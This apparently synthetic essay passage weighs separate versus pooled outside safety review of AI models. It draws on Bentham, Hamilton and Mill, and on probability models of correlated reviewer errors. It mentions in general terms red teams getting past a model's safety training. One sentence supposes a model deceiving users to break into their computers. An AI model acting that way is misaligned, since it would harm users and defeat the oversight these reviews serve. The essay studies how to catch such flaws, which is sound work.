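# Separate or Pooled Review of Safety Evaluations for Advanced Technologies

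## What separate and pooled review mean

In a safety review, people who did not build a technology examine it for ways it could cause harm, usually before its release. They often also judge how likely the harm is. When the danger may be large, one reviewer seldom seems enough, so whoever orders the review has to decide how several reviewers should work.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that writes software and answers questions about laboratory biology. Three outside teams have agreed to test it for two weeks. The developer can ask each team for its own report, or it can have the teams work together and write one.

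In a **separate review**, each team examines the same model without seeing the others' work and delivers its own report. The three reports will overlap and may disagree. In a **pooled review**, the teams work as one group, talk as they go, and deliver a single report. The developer could also order a **divided review**, in which one team tries to make the model break into computer systems, another asks it biology questions, and the third looks for signs of deception. A divided review also produces a report from each team, but no two teams check the same thing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists outside assessments of GPT-5 that ranged from offensive cybersecurity to the planning of wet-lab work, and these look closer to a divided review.

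Whoever receives separate reports has to combine them. **Merged findings** are the resulting list, compiled without any discussion among the reviewers. Suppose a model has ten real flaws, though nobody involved can know that. The first team reports five flaws, of which four are real. The second reports four, of which three are real, and the third reports three, all real. Removing duplicates reduces these twelve entries to eight, made up of six real flaws and two mistakes. A cautious developer acts on all eight. A developer short of engineers might act only on the three that at least two teams reported. All three are real, but this rule discards three other real flaws along with the two mistakes.

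Nobody can tell from these numbers what the same people would have reported as one group. Discussion might have exposed both mistakes. It might also have persuaded a reviewer to drop a real flaw that the others could not see, or one team's half-finished idea might have led another to a seventh flaw. Most of the dispute over separate and pooled review is about which of these effects is larger.

The arrangements can also be nested or run in sequence. When three outside teams work separately, the members of each team still talk to one another all day, so review is pooled within each team. A developer can also ask for three private reports followed by a meeting, or for a joint report with signed dissents.

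Regulators have so far largely left open whether evaluators should work together or apart. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes two rules on outside evaluation. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit. A developer could satisfy the quoted words either way. Both rules require independence, a word with two meanings that are worth keeping separate.

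### Two kinds of independence

Reviewers can be independent of each other without being independent of the developer, and vice versa. **Independence between reviewers** means that no reviewer influences another's judgement. **Independence from the developer** means that a reviewer's pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the maker of the technology.

A developer could ask three of its own engineers, in three different cities, to evaluate the same model. Each would work alone for a week, unaware that the others had the same assignment, and then send a memo to the head of product, who would be free to ignore it. The engineers would be independent of one another, but all three would be paid by the firm that wants to release the model.

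A parliament might appoint five professors to review a model, with public money, a legal right to examine it and a duty to publish. The company has no hold on any of them. But they meet every week, by the third meeting they all know what the chair thinks, and in the end all five sign the chair's draft. Their signatures probably represent fewer than five separate opinions.

Writing on AI evaluation is mostly concerned with the developer's influence, as is the older engineering tradition of checking other people's software. The National Academies in the United States describe a checking team's independence as its freedom to operate without interference or restraint, and NASA divides that independence into technical, managerial and cost layers. Outside evaluators of AI models have only part of this freedom. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*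 (2026) reports that engagements typically happen when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers also decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many early audits labeled "external" as hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results.

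Contracts can fix some of this. OpenAI states that its payments to assessors never depend on their results, though it also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, also refuses funding that depends on results, and does not let developers redact unfavourable findings. Charnock and colleagues would require, at minimum, that the evaluator have full editorial control.

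None of these terms bears on whether evaluators influence one another. A team with a guaranteed right to publish can still read a rival's draft. But the two kinds of independence are sometimes related. Evaluators who hope for more work from a developer may soften their findings, as Charnock and colleagues warn, and three teams paid by the same developer may all have the same incentive, even if they never speak to one another. A shared briefing can have a similar effect. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, suggests that testers who attack a model may need documentation of its known vulnerabilities to avoid redundant effort. Every team then starts from the same list. As a result, even separate reviewers may share mistakes more often than chance would produce. Such mistakes are called **correlated errors**, and separation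 alone does not remove them.

### Searching and judging

A reviewer may have to search for flaws, which produces a list, or judge a risk, which produces a number or a verdict, such as "a 5% chance of serious misuse in the first year" or "safe enough to release". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed synthesis of research, makes the same distinction in its glossary, which defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A search finds hazards, so someone still has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be.

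The best-known searchers are **red teams**, who are assigned to make a system fail or to attack the case for its safety. With an AI model, they may write prompts that get past its safety training, wear down its refusals over a long conversation, or look for situations in which its rules conflict. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with what it calls holistic review. Holistic reviewers may not test the model themselves. They follow the developer's argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, looking for errors such as treating the absence of evidence for a danger as evidence of its absence. OpenAI similarly distinguishes red teaming, which is meant to stress-test safeguards, from an exercise in which it asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a model and score how much practical help it would give a novice.

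The best arrangement depends on the task. When testers are searching for flaws, the developer can usually verify a finding without other testers' agreement. If one team finds a prompt that gets the model past its safeguards, the developer can confirm it by running the prompt, even if the other two teams didn't report it. (This may take several tries, because the same prompt can produce different answers.) Another report can add entries to the merged list but cannot remove any. The case for keeping searchers apart is therefore that they will explore different parts of the system, while the case for pooling them is that they will duplicate less work and catch one another's mistakes.

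Estimates do not accumulate in this way. If the three teams put the chance of serious misuse at 1%, 5% and 30%, the developer cannot act on all three. It has to average them, pick one, or have the teams argue until they agree. The team at 30% may know something that the others missed, in which case the argument moves everybody towards the truth, or it may merely have the most forceful speaker. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, since in both cases the teams start with different numbers and end with one.

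Agreement among reviewers also means different things in separate and pooled review. The Frontier Model Forum observes that confidence in a safety claim grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. A developer can observe this kind of agreement only if the parties reached their conclusions before they talked. If three teams separately arrive at 5%, the developer learns something about how firm the number is. A joint report of 5% provides that information only if the group also records its members' initial estimates.

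Most real reviews mix the tasks. A red team that ranks its findings by severity has begun to judge, and a panel that must estimate a risk usually has to search first for ways things could go wrong. Even so, applying evidence about one task to the other requires an argument.

### What makes one review better than another

**Coverage** is the share of real flaws that a review finds, and a **false alarm** is a reported flaw that isn't real. The merged list above included six of the ten real flaws and two false alarms. Writers on AI evaluation call it a false negative when evaluators miss or underrate a danger, and a false positive when they overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. Both errors become more likely when evaluators get little access, technical information and time, which is usually the case according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability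 Evaluations* (2026).

Whether to risk more missed items or more false alarms depends on the purpose. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer may prefer high recall, to avoid missing a strong candidate, or high precision, to keep out weak ones. Recall is the same as coverage. Precision is the share of reported items that are real, six out of eight in the merged list, so false alarms lower it. In a safety review, a missed flaw may harm people outside the company, while a false alarm takes engineers' time and perhaps causes a delay. This favours coverage, at least until the list grows so long that nobody works through it.

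Outside an experiment, coverage can't be calculated because nobody knows how many flaws a real model has. Experimenters can plant faults and count how many reviewers find. In the field, one can only wait for accidents or compare how many flaws reviewers found under each arrangement.

The accuracy of a risk estimate is even harder to measure. If a team gives an accident a 5% chance and it happens, the estimate may have been wrong, or the accident may have been bad luck. Telling which requires a record of many estimates, to check whether events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. No such record exists for unprecedented catastrophes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore treats independent evaluations as snapshots of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and considers the science not yet mature enough for them to certify that a system is safe.

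Separate and pooled review also differ in whether a reader can see who concluded what, and why. If a joint report from the three teams rates the risk of misuse as "low", a member of the developer's board cannot tell whether all three agreed or two outvoted the third. The report by Bengio and colleagues, to which over 100 experts contributed, carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups. The disclaimer accurately describes a synthesis, but it also means that a given sentence in the report may not be any one person's opinion.

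Separate reports have an advantage here, but naming the evaluator is not enough. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance hosted by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose enough for readers to assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, replicate it. Developers often omit such detail when they describe outside tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's to prevent its findings from being taken out of context.

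Cost and delay limit how far anyone can pursue these aims. Evaluators have limited money, people and time, as UK AISI notes, and developers also have to spend staff time on evaluations. Few organisations can do the work, and repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results for its open-weight model gpt-oss because the experiments were too expensive to repeat. The National Academies warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checking, even though costly errors and large software changes are reasons to expand it.

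A fair comparison between arrangements therefore gives each the same amount of reviewer time, which in the example is three teams for two weeks. In that time, divided review covers the most material because no two teams examine the same part. Separate review uses some hours to examine the same material more than once, and leaves the developer to reconcile the reports. Pooled review uses some hours for meetings. A trial in which three separate reviewers beat a pooled pair would provide little evidence about the effect of separation, since the third reviewer might explain the whole difference.

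### Where the evidence comes from

In the oldest material, which is political, Jeremy Bentham, Alexander Hamilton and John Stuart Mill argued over whether public business should be run by boards or by individuals who answer for it. Such arguments can identify a mechanism, such as board members avoiding responsibility for shared decisions, but cannot measure how large its effect is. Probability theory can show exactly how much is gained by using several reviewers if their errors are independent, and how the gain shrinks as the errors become correlated, but the actual correlation between reviewers' errors has to be observed.

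Experiments come closest to a direct test. Researchers can give people a document with planted faults, or a question with a known answer, randomly assign them to separate or pooled review, and count hits and false alarms. But the tasks are usually small and artificial, with little at stake. Records from mammography, drug approval and earthquake hazard studies cover professionals doing work with real consequences, and in breast screening a later diagnosis can show which reader was right. However, institutions that arrange their reviewers differently tend to differ in many other ways, so the cause of a better record can be hard to isolate.

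Case histories, such as those of the space shuttle and of particle colliders, show how a single dissenting opinion moved through an organisation and where it stopped. They do not show how often that happens, and people tend to write up the cases that ended badly. Outside reviews of AI systems deal directly with the technology of interest, but they are recent, and it may take years to learn what they missed. With panels of AI models as reviewers, researchers can cheaply repeat the same review thousands of times under different arrangements, which none of the human evidence allows. But people may not behave as the models do, and models with similar training may share errors more than human reviewers do.

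## Bentham, Hamilton and Mill on commissions and single authors

In 1822 Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, published a pamphlet, *Codification Proposal*, in which he offered to write a complete body of law for any country that wanted one. Its full title includes "observations respecting the hands" best suited to compose the first draft. Bentham expected most governments to give such work to a commission or committee, which he thought was a mistake. He argued that each draft should have a single author and that a country should collect as many drafts as it can. His argument favors separate over pooled work, though it concerns writing laws rather than checking technologies.

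John Bowring, Bentham's editor, reprinted the pamphlet in volume 4 of *The Works of Jeremy Bentham*. Bentham worked out the argument in manuscripts of 1821 and 1822, which belong to a collection of some 60,000 at University College London, according to the catalogue Archives Hub. These are rough drafts. Bentham often left two or three alternative words in a sentence, and on one sheet he told himself to rewrite the text, so the manuscripts show how he reasoned but not always the wording he settled on.

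### One hand for each draft

Bentham wanted a code to cover all of the law and to give the reasons for each provision beside it. He called these reasons the "rationale". For example, punishment is an evil in itself, so the drafter would have to show that a given punishment would probably do more good than harm and that no milder measure would do the same good.

His simplest reason for wanting a single author was consistency. In a manuscript of December 1821 he wrote that all parts of the body of law should, if possible, be written by one person. Parts written by different people may conflict. Suppose one drafter defines theft as taking what belongs to someone else, while another, writing the law of sales, lets ownership pass as soon as buyer and seller agree on a price. A buyer who then carries off the goods without paying has taken his own property and so has not committed theft, a result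 neither drafter intended.

Bentham also claimed that each part, taken by itself, would be better if one person wrote it. His argument relied on what he called sinister interest, a private interest that draws an official away from the public interest. Schofield, in *Utility and Democracy*, dates the notion to about 1804 and argues that it greatly affected Bentham's understanding of politics. In the manuscripts, Bentham wrote that the influence of sinister interests increases in proportion to the number of hands. Lawyers were his main example. The public gains from clear laws and few lawsuits, but advocates earn more when suits are numerous and expensive, and judges have more power when the law leaves them more discretion. A commission of five lawyers would therefore have five members with a reason to keep the law obscure.

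But interests add up in this way only if they align. A landlord and a tenant on the same commission would want opposite rules on eviction, and each would have a motive to find fault with the other's clauses. A landlord drafting alone would meet no such resistance until he published. Bentham could have replied that the two might trade favours at the expense of people outside the commission. That surely happens, but he had no evidence of how often commissioners trade favours rather than check one another. His claim is most convincing for a group whose members all want the same thing, as he believed lawyers did. Three evaluators who all hope for more work from the same developer would be such a group.

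Later writers remembered Bentham's argument about blame. In May 1821 he wrote that "A Board is a screen: a folding-screen", and he thought that any kind of misconduct could hide behind it. When something goes wrong, each member says "Not in me but in those others is the fault", and outsiders can seldom prove him wrong. Each additional member weakens the force of public opinion on the rest. In a manuscript from June 1821, Bentham added that a board weakens encouragement as well as restraint, so its members also have less reason to do exceptionally well.

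Commissions create two separate problems. One is concealment, where outsiders can't tell who was responsible. The other is dilution, where members feel less of the blame because they share it, even when everybody knows they were responsible. Publishing the members' votes would fix concealment but not dilution.

Bentham wanted a single author who was also independent of the client, and he treated these as separate conditions. He argued that a lone drafter who worked for a monarch would write the monarch's interests into the code and then slip in as many of his own as he could. So the drafter should hold no political power and should not depend on anyone who did. Bentham even wanted him unpaid. Payment by the year would reward delay, payment on completion would reward haste, and payment in advance would leave it doubtful whether the work ever got done. Any payment would require a patron, whose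 wishes the drafter would try to guess. Bentham conceded that unpaid work would exclude people who could not support themselves while they did it.

Finally, Bentham thought a foreigner would make the best drafter, because a foreigner has no stake in local abuses and because native readers would notice his prejudices, which they don't share. His ideal drafter was therefore a single unpaid foreigner. Bentham fit this description himself, since he was offering his services abroad and had already returned a present from Emperor Alexander of Russia. He was not a neutral judge of his argument, though it may still be sound.

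### As many drafts as possible

Even if more drafters bring in more sinister interests, Bentham can invite dozens of them because their texts are kept separate. A commission blends its members' interests into one document, and no reader can separate them. With rival drafts, each author's bias stays in that author's text, which a reader can compare with a draft by someone who does not share the bias.

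In a manuscript of January 1822, Bentham gave his reasons for wanting as many unpaid competitors as a government could get. More drafts improve the chance that the fittest is among them, and the losing drafts suggest corrections to the winner. A large number also makes it more likely that the chosen draft comes from somebody outside the government, free of the temptations of office.

Bentham acknowledged that those in power could ignore every draft they received, and that nothing could force a legislature to use a good one. But if the drafts were public, voters could ask their representatives at the next election why they had passed over a useful provision in a named draft, and the printed rationale would make the question harder to dodge. He compared the text of a draft to a snaffle, a mild bit for a horse, and the rationale to a curb, a harsher one.

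He also thought no government had tried this because those in power find it much easier to block an unwelcome proposal from being introduced than to reject it afterwards, and so prefer to limit who may propose anything. A developer wary of bad news has a similar reason to commission one report instead of three, since it will never have to explain why it disregarded the other two.

The argument holds only if the drafts really differ and somebody can recognise the best. Twenty codes copied from the same model offer little more choice than one, and comparing twenty complete codes, each with its reasons, could take longer than writing another. Bentham believed that the rationale would settle most comparisons because it would demonstrate the merit of each provision. This seems optimistic, since a skilful author can attach persuasive reasons to a bad provision, and readers who could reliably detect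 this would have little need for the reasons.

### The French and Swiss civil codes

Bentham could not test his claim about quality, because by his own account nobody had yet written a code of the kind he wanted. In a manuscript of November 1821 he conceded that Napoleon's codes came closest, but complained that they did not try to cover the whole field of law and that in place of a rationale they had only "loose observations hanging as it were in the region of the clouds".

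The concession is awkward for him, because a commission drafted the best known of those codes. In 1800 Napoleon, then First Consul, appointed four jurists (Tronchet, Portalis, Bigot de Préameneu and Maleville) to prepare a civil code, and they produced a draft within months. The higher courts commented on it, the Council of State debated it at length, and it became law in 1804. It is still in force, though much amended, and legislators in Europe and Latin America used it as a model.

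The Swiss civil code is closer to the single-author code Bentham wanted. Eugen Huber, a law professor, had spent years surveying the private law of the Swiss cantons when the federal government asked him in 1892 to draft a national code. Experts and members of parliament revised his text, but most of the design remained his. Parliament adopted the code in 1907, it took effect in 1912, and Turkey adopted most of it in 1926. Lawyers often praise its plain language and clear structure.

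If the Swiss code is more coherent than the French one, that could count in Bentham's favour. But Huber also had far more time than the French commissioners and could learn from a century of experience with other countries' codes. The French commissioners could draw on three drafts that Cambacérès had presented in the 1790s, none of which became law. This gave them some of the benefit that Bentham expected from rival drafts, although Cambacérès had presented his one after another.

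Two codes are too few to show whether single authors do better on average. But four people working closely together wrote one that has lasted more than two centuries, which counts against the strong form of Bentham's claim.

### Hamilton on executives and legislatures

Alexander Hamilton argued before Bentham did that groups hide their members' faults. In March 1788, while urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed constitution of the United States, he published an essay in *The Independent Journal* on why the country should have one president instead of an executive council. The essay, *The Executive Department Further Considered*, is now better known as *Federalist 70*. Hamilton argued that an executive needs energy, which comes first of all from unity, and that it must also be safe for a republic, which requires that it depend on the people and answer to them.

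Hamilton denied that choosing a single president over a council meant trading safety for energy. Plurality, he wrote, "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He thought it more important that officials be open to censure than to punishment, because they prove unworthy of trust much more often than they commit crimes. When several people share an office, they accuse one another, and the public can't work out whom to censure. Hamilton extended the objection to a council that only advises a single executive. A president could always claim that the council had overruled him or had been too divided to agree on anything better, so it would almost always be "a cloak to his faults".

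Hamilton made an exception for legislatures, where he conceded that quick decisions more often do harm than good. Disagreement there may sometimes block a useful law, but it also makes members deliberate and restrains the majority. He saw no comparable benefit in an executive, which has to act on a decision once it has been made, and where continued opposition only gets in the way. Bentham also wanted a large elected body to enact the laws, and limited the role of a single author to drafting them.

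Reviewing a technology before its release is more like the work of Hamilton's legislature than that of his executive. Disagreement among the reviewers delays the review, but nobody outside is exposed to the danger yet. Deciding whether to release the technology, or shutting it down during an accident, is executive work. Hamilton's essay therefore supports giving those decisions to one identifiable person, but it offers little reason to have only one reviewer.

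Hamilton observed that men often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it or dislike those who did, and that once they have disapproved of it, self-love keeps them opposed. In a pooled review, an objection may therefore reflect rivalry more than evidence. Separate review has a similar problem, since reviewers who have already signed their reports may defend them at a later meeting for longer than the evidence warrants.

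### Mill on boards and their advisers

In chapter 14 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill quoted Bentham with approval, in the short form "Boards are screens", and then distinguished two cases that Bentham had treated as one. Mill argued that when an act requires the consent of several officials, each remains answerable because he has assented to it, although he feels it less because others are involved. He thought it much worse when a board decides by majority behind closed doors, because nobody knows who voted for the act and so nobody can be made to answer for it.

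A joint safety report could fall under either description. If three teams all sign it, each has endorsed the conclusion and can be asked to defend it. If a panel publishes a majority finding without the votes, any member can later hint that he opposed it. Signatures and recorded votes remove the concealment Bentham complained of, but not the dilution of responsibility.

Mill wanted one person to take each executive decision, with advice from several others. The head of a department is usually a politician without professional knowledge of its business, and Mill thought that no one who habitually relies on his own knowledge or on a single adviser judges well. He thought the ministers for the army and the navy, for instance, should each have a council of experienced professionals who serve fixed terms and do not have to resign when the minister does. Council members should not be able to keep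 silent without discredit, and the minister should have to consider their recommendations, whether or not he adopts them.

He found his model in the councils that advised the Governor-General and the provincial governors in India under the East India Company. Every member was expected to give an opinion. When members differed, they recorded their reasons, and the governor recorded his. In ordinary cases the majority prevailed, but the governor could set aside even a unanimous council if he put his reasons in writing. Parliament could call for the documents and see what each person had advised and why. Under such rules Hamilton's cloak no longer works, because a governor cannot say that his council overruled him when everyone knows that he could have overruled it. (The appendix that the physicist Richard Feynman wrote to the 1986 report on the space shuttle *Challenger* is a later instance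 of one member's recorded opinion.)

Mill called this arrangement one of the most successful in political history, but he had worked for the Company for thirty-five years and didn't compare its councils with those of any other government. He also admitted that a member's opinion was "very often a simple acquiescence". The members discussed the business together, so a junior member might simply agree with a senior one who had already spoken. Recorded opinions show who agreed, but not whether anyone reached the same view independently. To show that, the members would have to write down their opinions before the discussion, and Mill doesn't describe them doing this.

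In the same chapter, Mill argued that one authority should control all the means to a single purpose, such as an efficient army. If independent departments each manage one part, each presses its own requirements and nobody looks after the whole. Similarly, one team can test an AI model well for hacking and another can test it well for deception, while nobody asks whether the model could deceive its users in order to break into their computers. Somebody has to be accountable for the dangers that neither team's tests cover.

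Mill did want a group to draft laws. In chapter 5 of the same book, he proposed that a commission no larger than a cabinet draw up all legislation. Parliament could instruct it to prepare a law and could pass, reject or return the result, but could not rewrite it. His reason was much the same as Bentham's argument from consistency. Whoever writes one provision has to foresee its effect on all the others, and a large assembly that amends a bill clause by clause cannot do this. Mill concluded that a code should have very few authors, rather than the single author Bentham wanted.

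Mill could recommend a commission here without contradicting what he wrote about boards, because the commission would decide nothing. Parliament would vote on the law and answer for it. But the commissioners could still blame one another for a badly written clause, which is what Bentham objected to.

### How far the argument applies to safety review

The argument from consistency hardly applies to a search for hazards. If two teams find different ways past a model's refusals, both can be right, and the developer can fix each flaw separately. Consistency matters more when someone has to argue from the findings to a verdict. Suppose one chapter of a safety case assumes that only vetted customers will use the model, while another relies on data from its release to the general public. The conclusion may not follow, even if each chapter is sound by itself. A single author, or a few who work closely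 together, would be more likely to notice the conflict. Bentham's case for a single author and Mill's for very few therefore apply better to the final assessment than to the search.

The argument for many drafts, by contrast, is stronger for a search for flaws than it was for a legal code. A country can adopt only one civil code, so most of the work in the other drafts is wasted, but a developer can use the findings of every report. Checking whether a reported flaw is real also usually takes less work than judging which of twenty codes would make a nation happiest.

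The argument about blame is harder to apply to reviewers than to drafters. Everyone can read a badly drafted article, but a reviewer's worst failure is to say nothing about a flaw, and readers of the report cannot see what is missing from it. If a pooled review fails to mention a flaw that later causes an accident, each member can say that he thought a colleague was looking at that part. If three teams report separately and only one finds the flaw, readers can see that the other two missed it. But if all three miss it, each can point out that the others did no better, so reviewers can screen one another from blame even if they have never met.

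Bentham and Hamilton also assumed that people who expect to be blamed will do better work. This is plausible for a drafter, who has to write every article, but a reviewer can choose what to leave out. If reviewers are blamed only for the hazards they miss, a sensible reviewer will report every passing doubt and raise many false alarms. If they are blamed mainly for delaying a product with false alarms, they will keep their doubts to themselves. Naming a review's author strengthens whichever incentive already exists.

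Mill's requirement that advisers record their reasons gives some protection against both, because a reader can then judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. A reviewer who looked in sensible places and missed an obscure flaw has done better than one who filled a report with guesses, even if one of the guesses was right. A safety reviewer's record would have to include the tests that found nothing, because otherwise readers could not tell whether a part of the system had passed inspection or had never been examined.

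## What probability theory says about several reviewers

Bentham wanted governments to collect as many drafts as they could, because having more drafts made a good one more likely, but he could not say how much each extra draft would add. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much each extra reviewer adds to a search for flaws. That amount depends on how often each reviewer misses a flaw and how often reviewers miss the same flaws.

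In the ideal case, every reviewer has the same probability, q, of missing any given flaw, and one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that another will miss it too. The chance that all n reviewers miss the flaw is then q^n. If each reviewer misses half of the flaws, a quarter get past two reviewers, an eighth get past three, and about one in a thousand get past ten. In this case, a developer could reach any level of coverage short of 100% by hiring enough reviewers, even mediocre ones.

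### Some flaws are harder to find than others

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact, and the computer acts on the majority's output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the technique offers less of this kind of gain than software engineers once hoped. Even if the teams never influence one another, their programs will tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. A flight control program, for instance, is more likely to go wrong during a landing in turbulent wind than in level flight on a calm day. If one program has just failed on an unknown input, the input was probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to have failed as well.

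Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Neither coin affects the other, and each lands tails half of the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to the search for faults in a single program, which is much closer to a safety review. Each flaw now has its own q, the probability that a reviewer misses it. The share of flaws that n reviewers all miss is the average of q^n over the flaws, which is never smaller than (average q)^n. For two reviewers, the difference is the variance of q, which is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

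Suppose that reviewers miss half of the flaws with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. A single reviewer still misses 50% on average. But three reviewers all miss 0.8% of the easy flaws and 51.2% of the hard ones, which averages 26%, about twice the 12.5% of the ideal case. The gap widens as reviewers are added:

| Separate reviewers | Flaws all of them miss, if q is always 0.5 | Flaws all of them miss, if q is 0.2 for half and 0.8 for half |
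|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.4% |

Returns diminish faster in the last column because each reviewer leaves mostly hard flaws for the next. Of the flaws that one reviewer misses, 80% are hard, so another reviewer with the same abilities misses 68% of them.

Assuming independence can cause a very large error when the target failure rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five of them would together fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. They invented the spread for illustration because nobody had measured one, but a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson confirmed that separately written programs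 fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The model also favors separate reviewers by assuming that their results for any particular flaw are independent. A shared briefing can break that assumption. In the programming experiments that Bishop (1995) surveyed in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, the major cause of similar faults was the specification that all the teams used.

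### Reviewers who use different methods

A flaw may be hard to find by one method and easy by another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to cover this. If two reviewers use different methods, the share of flaws that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their miss rates across flaws. The covariance is negative when each method tends to catch what the other misses, and the pair then misses fewer flaws than it would if their misses were independent.

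Suppose method A has a 0.2 chance of missing each flaw in one half of the flaws and a 0.8 chance of missing each flaw in the other half, while method B has the reverse. Each method misses 50% of the flaws on average. But every flaw is easy for one of the methods to catch, so both miss only 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If the two methods' misses were independent across the whole set of flaws, both would miss 25%, and two reviewers who both used method A would miss 34%. It would take five reviewers using method A to do about as well as one reviewer using each method.

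Real methods are unlikely to complement each other so neatly. In their 2001 review of this research, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They did expect different methods to do better than repeated use of one, as long as the methods are about equally good. With three methods and five places to fill, for example, using two of the methods twice is better than using one of them three times. Littlewood and colleagues had also argued in 2000 that complementary methods were more realistic to hope for in finding faults than in writing programs, because testers already choose techniques that target different kinds of fault.

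Two reviewers using different methods don't always catch more flaws than two using the same method, however. Suppose method B misses 95% of the flaws that are easy for method A and 70% of those that are hard for it. B is slightly better than A on the hard flaws, but a pair using A and B would miss 37.5% of all flaws, while two reviewers using A would miss 34%.

A developer can have reviewers use different methods without pooling the review. It might ask one team to run automated attacks, another to hold long conversations with the model and a third to study its training data, and keep their findings separate until the end. All three would be looking for the same flaws, unlike the teams in a divided review.

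### The any-reviewer rule and majority rule

So far, a flaw counts as found if any reviewer reports it. Under this **any-reviewer rule**, flaws reported by mistake also count. Under **majority rule**, a finding counts only if more than half of the reviewers report it.

Suppose each of three reviewers independently detects a real flaw with probability 0.5 and wrongly reports a harmless behaviour with probability 0.1. If one reviewer's report is enough to flag a behaviour, the group detects 87.5% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 27.1% of the harmless behaviours. If a majority must report it, the group detects 50% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 2.8% of the harmless behaviours.

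If a model shows 100 suspicious behaviours, of which 20 are real flaws, the any-reviewer rule produces a list of about 17 or 18 flaws and 22 false alarms. Majority rule produces 10 flaws and about two false alarms. A single reviewer would also find 10 flaws, but with eight false alarms, so under majority rule the two extra reviewers reduce false alarms without finding more flaws. If the developer can check each entry easily, it should prefer the longer list from the any-reviewer rule.

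Majority rule is especially bad at keeping flaws that are hard to detect. Suppose each reviewer detects the easy half of the flaws with probability 0.8 and the hard half with probability 0.2. A majority of three reports about 90% of the easy flaws but only 10% of the hard ones. Reporting every flaw that at least one of the three detects would keep 49% of the hard ones. Adding reviewers makes majority rule worse for hard flaws, because a majority becomes less likely to detect a flaw that most people miss. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software that takes the majority output of several programs. In one of their examples, the failure rate falls as the number of programs increases to seven, then rises.

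The best-known argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability, and their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

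The theorem suits a question that every reviewer has considered, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, but not a search for flaws. A reviewer who never looked at a part of the system reports nothing about it, and majority rule counts that silence as a vote that the part is sound. Most reviewers will report nothing about a well-hidden flaw, so adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

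It also needs independent errors. When reviewers estimate a number, the **effective number of votes** shows how much correlation reduces the value of adding reviewers. It equals n/(1+(n−1)r), where n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, but correlation multiplies the result by 1+(n−1)r. Ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to about 3.3, and the limit for any number of reviewers is 1/r. Researchers have since measured this correlation among AI models that act as judges.

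The formula for the effective number of reviewers is a poor guide to coverage. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.36, so ten reviewers would have an effective number of about 2.4. With that number, the ideal formula predicts that about 20% of the flaws would escape all ten reviewers, but the correct figure is 5.4%. Averaging estimates does not remove the error that reviewers share, whereas another searcher can still find a hard flaw by luck or persistence. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together.

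### Estimating how many flaws remain

When two reviewers search the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither has found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then check how many in a later catch are marked.

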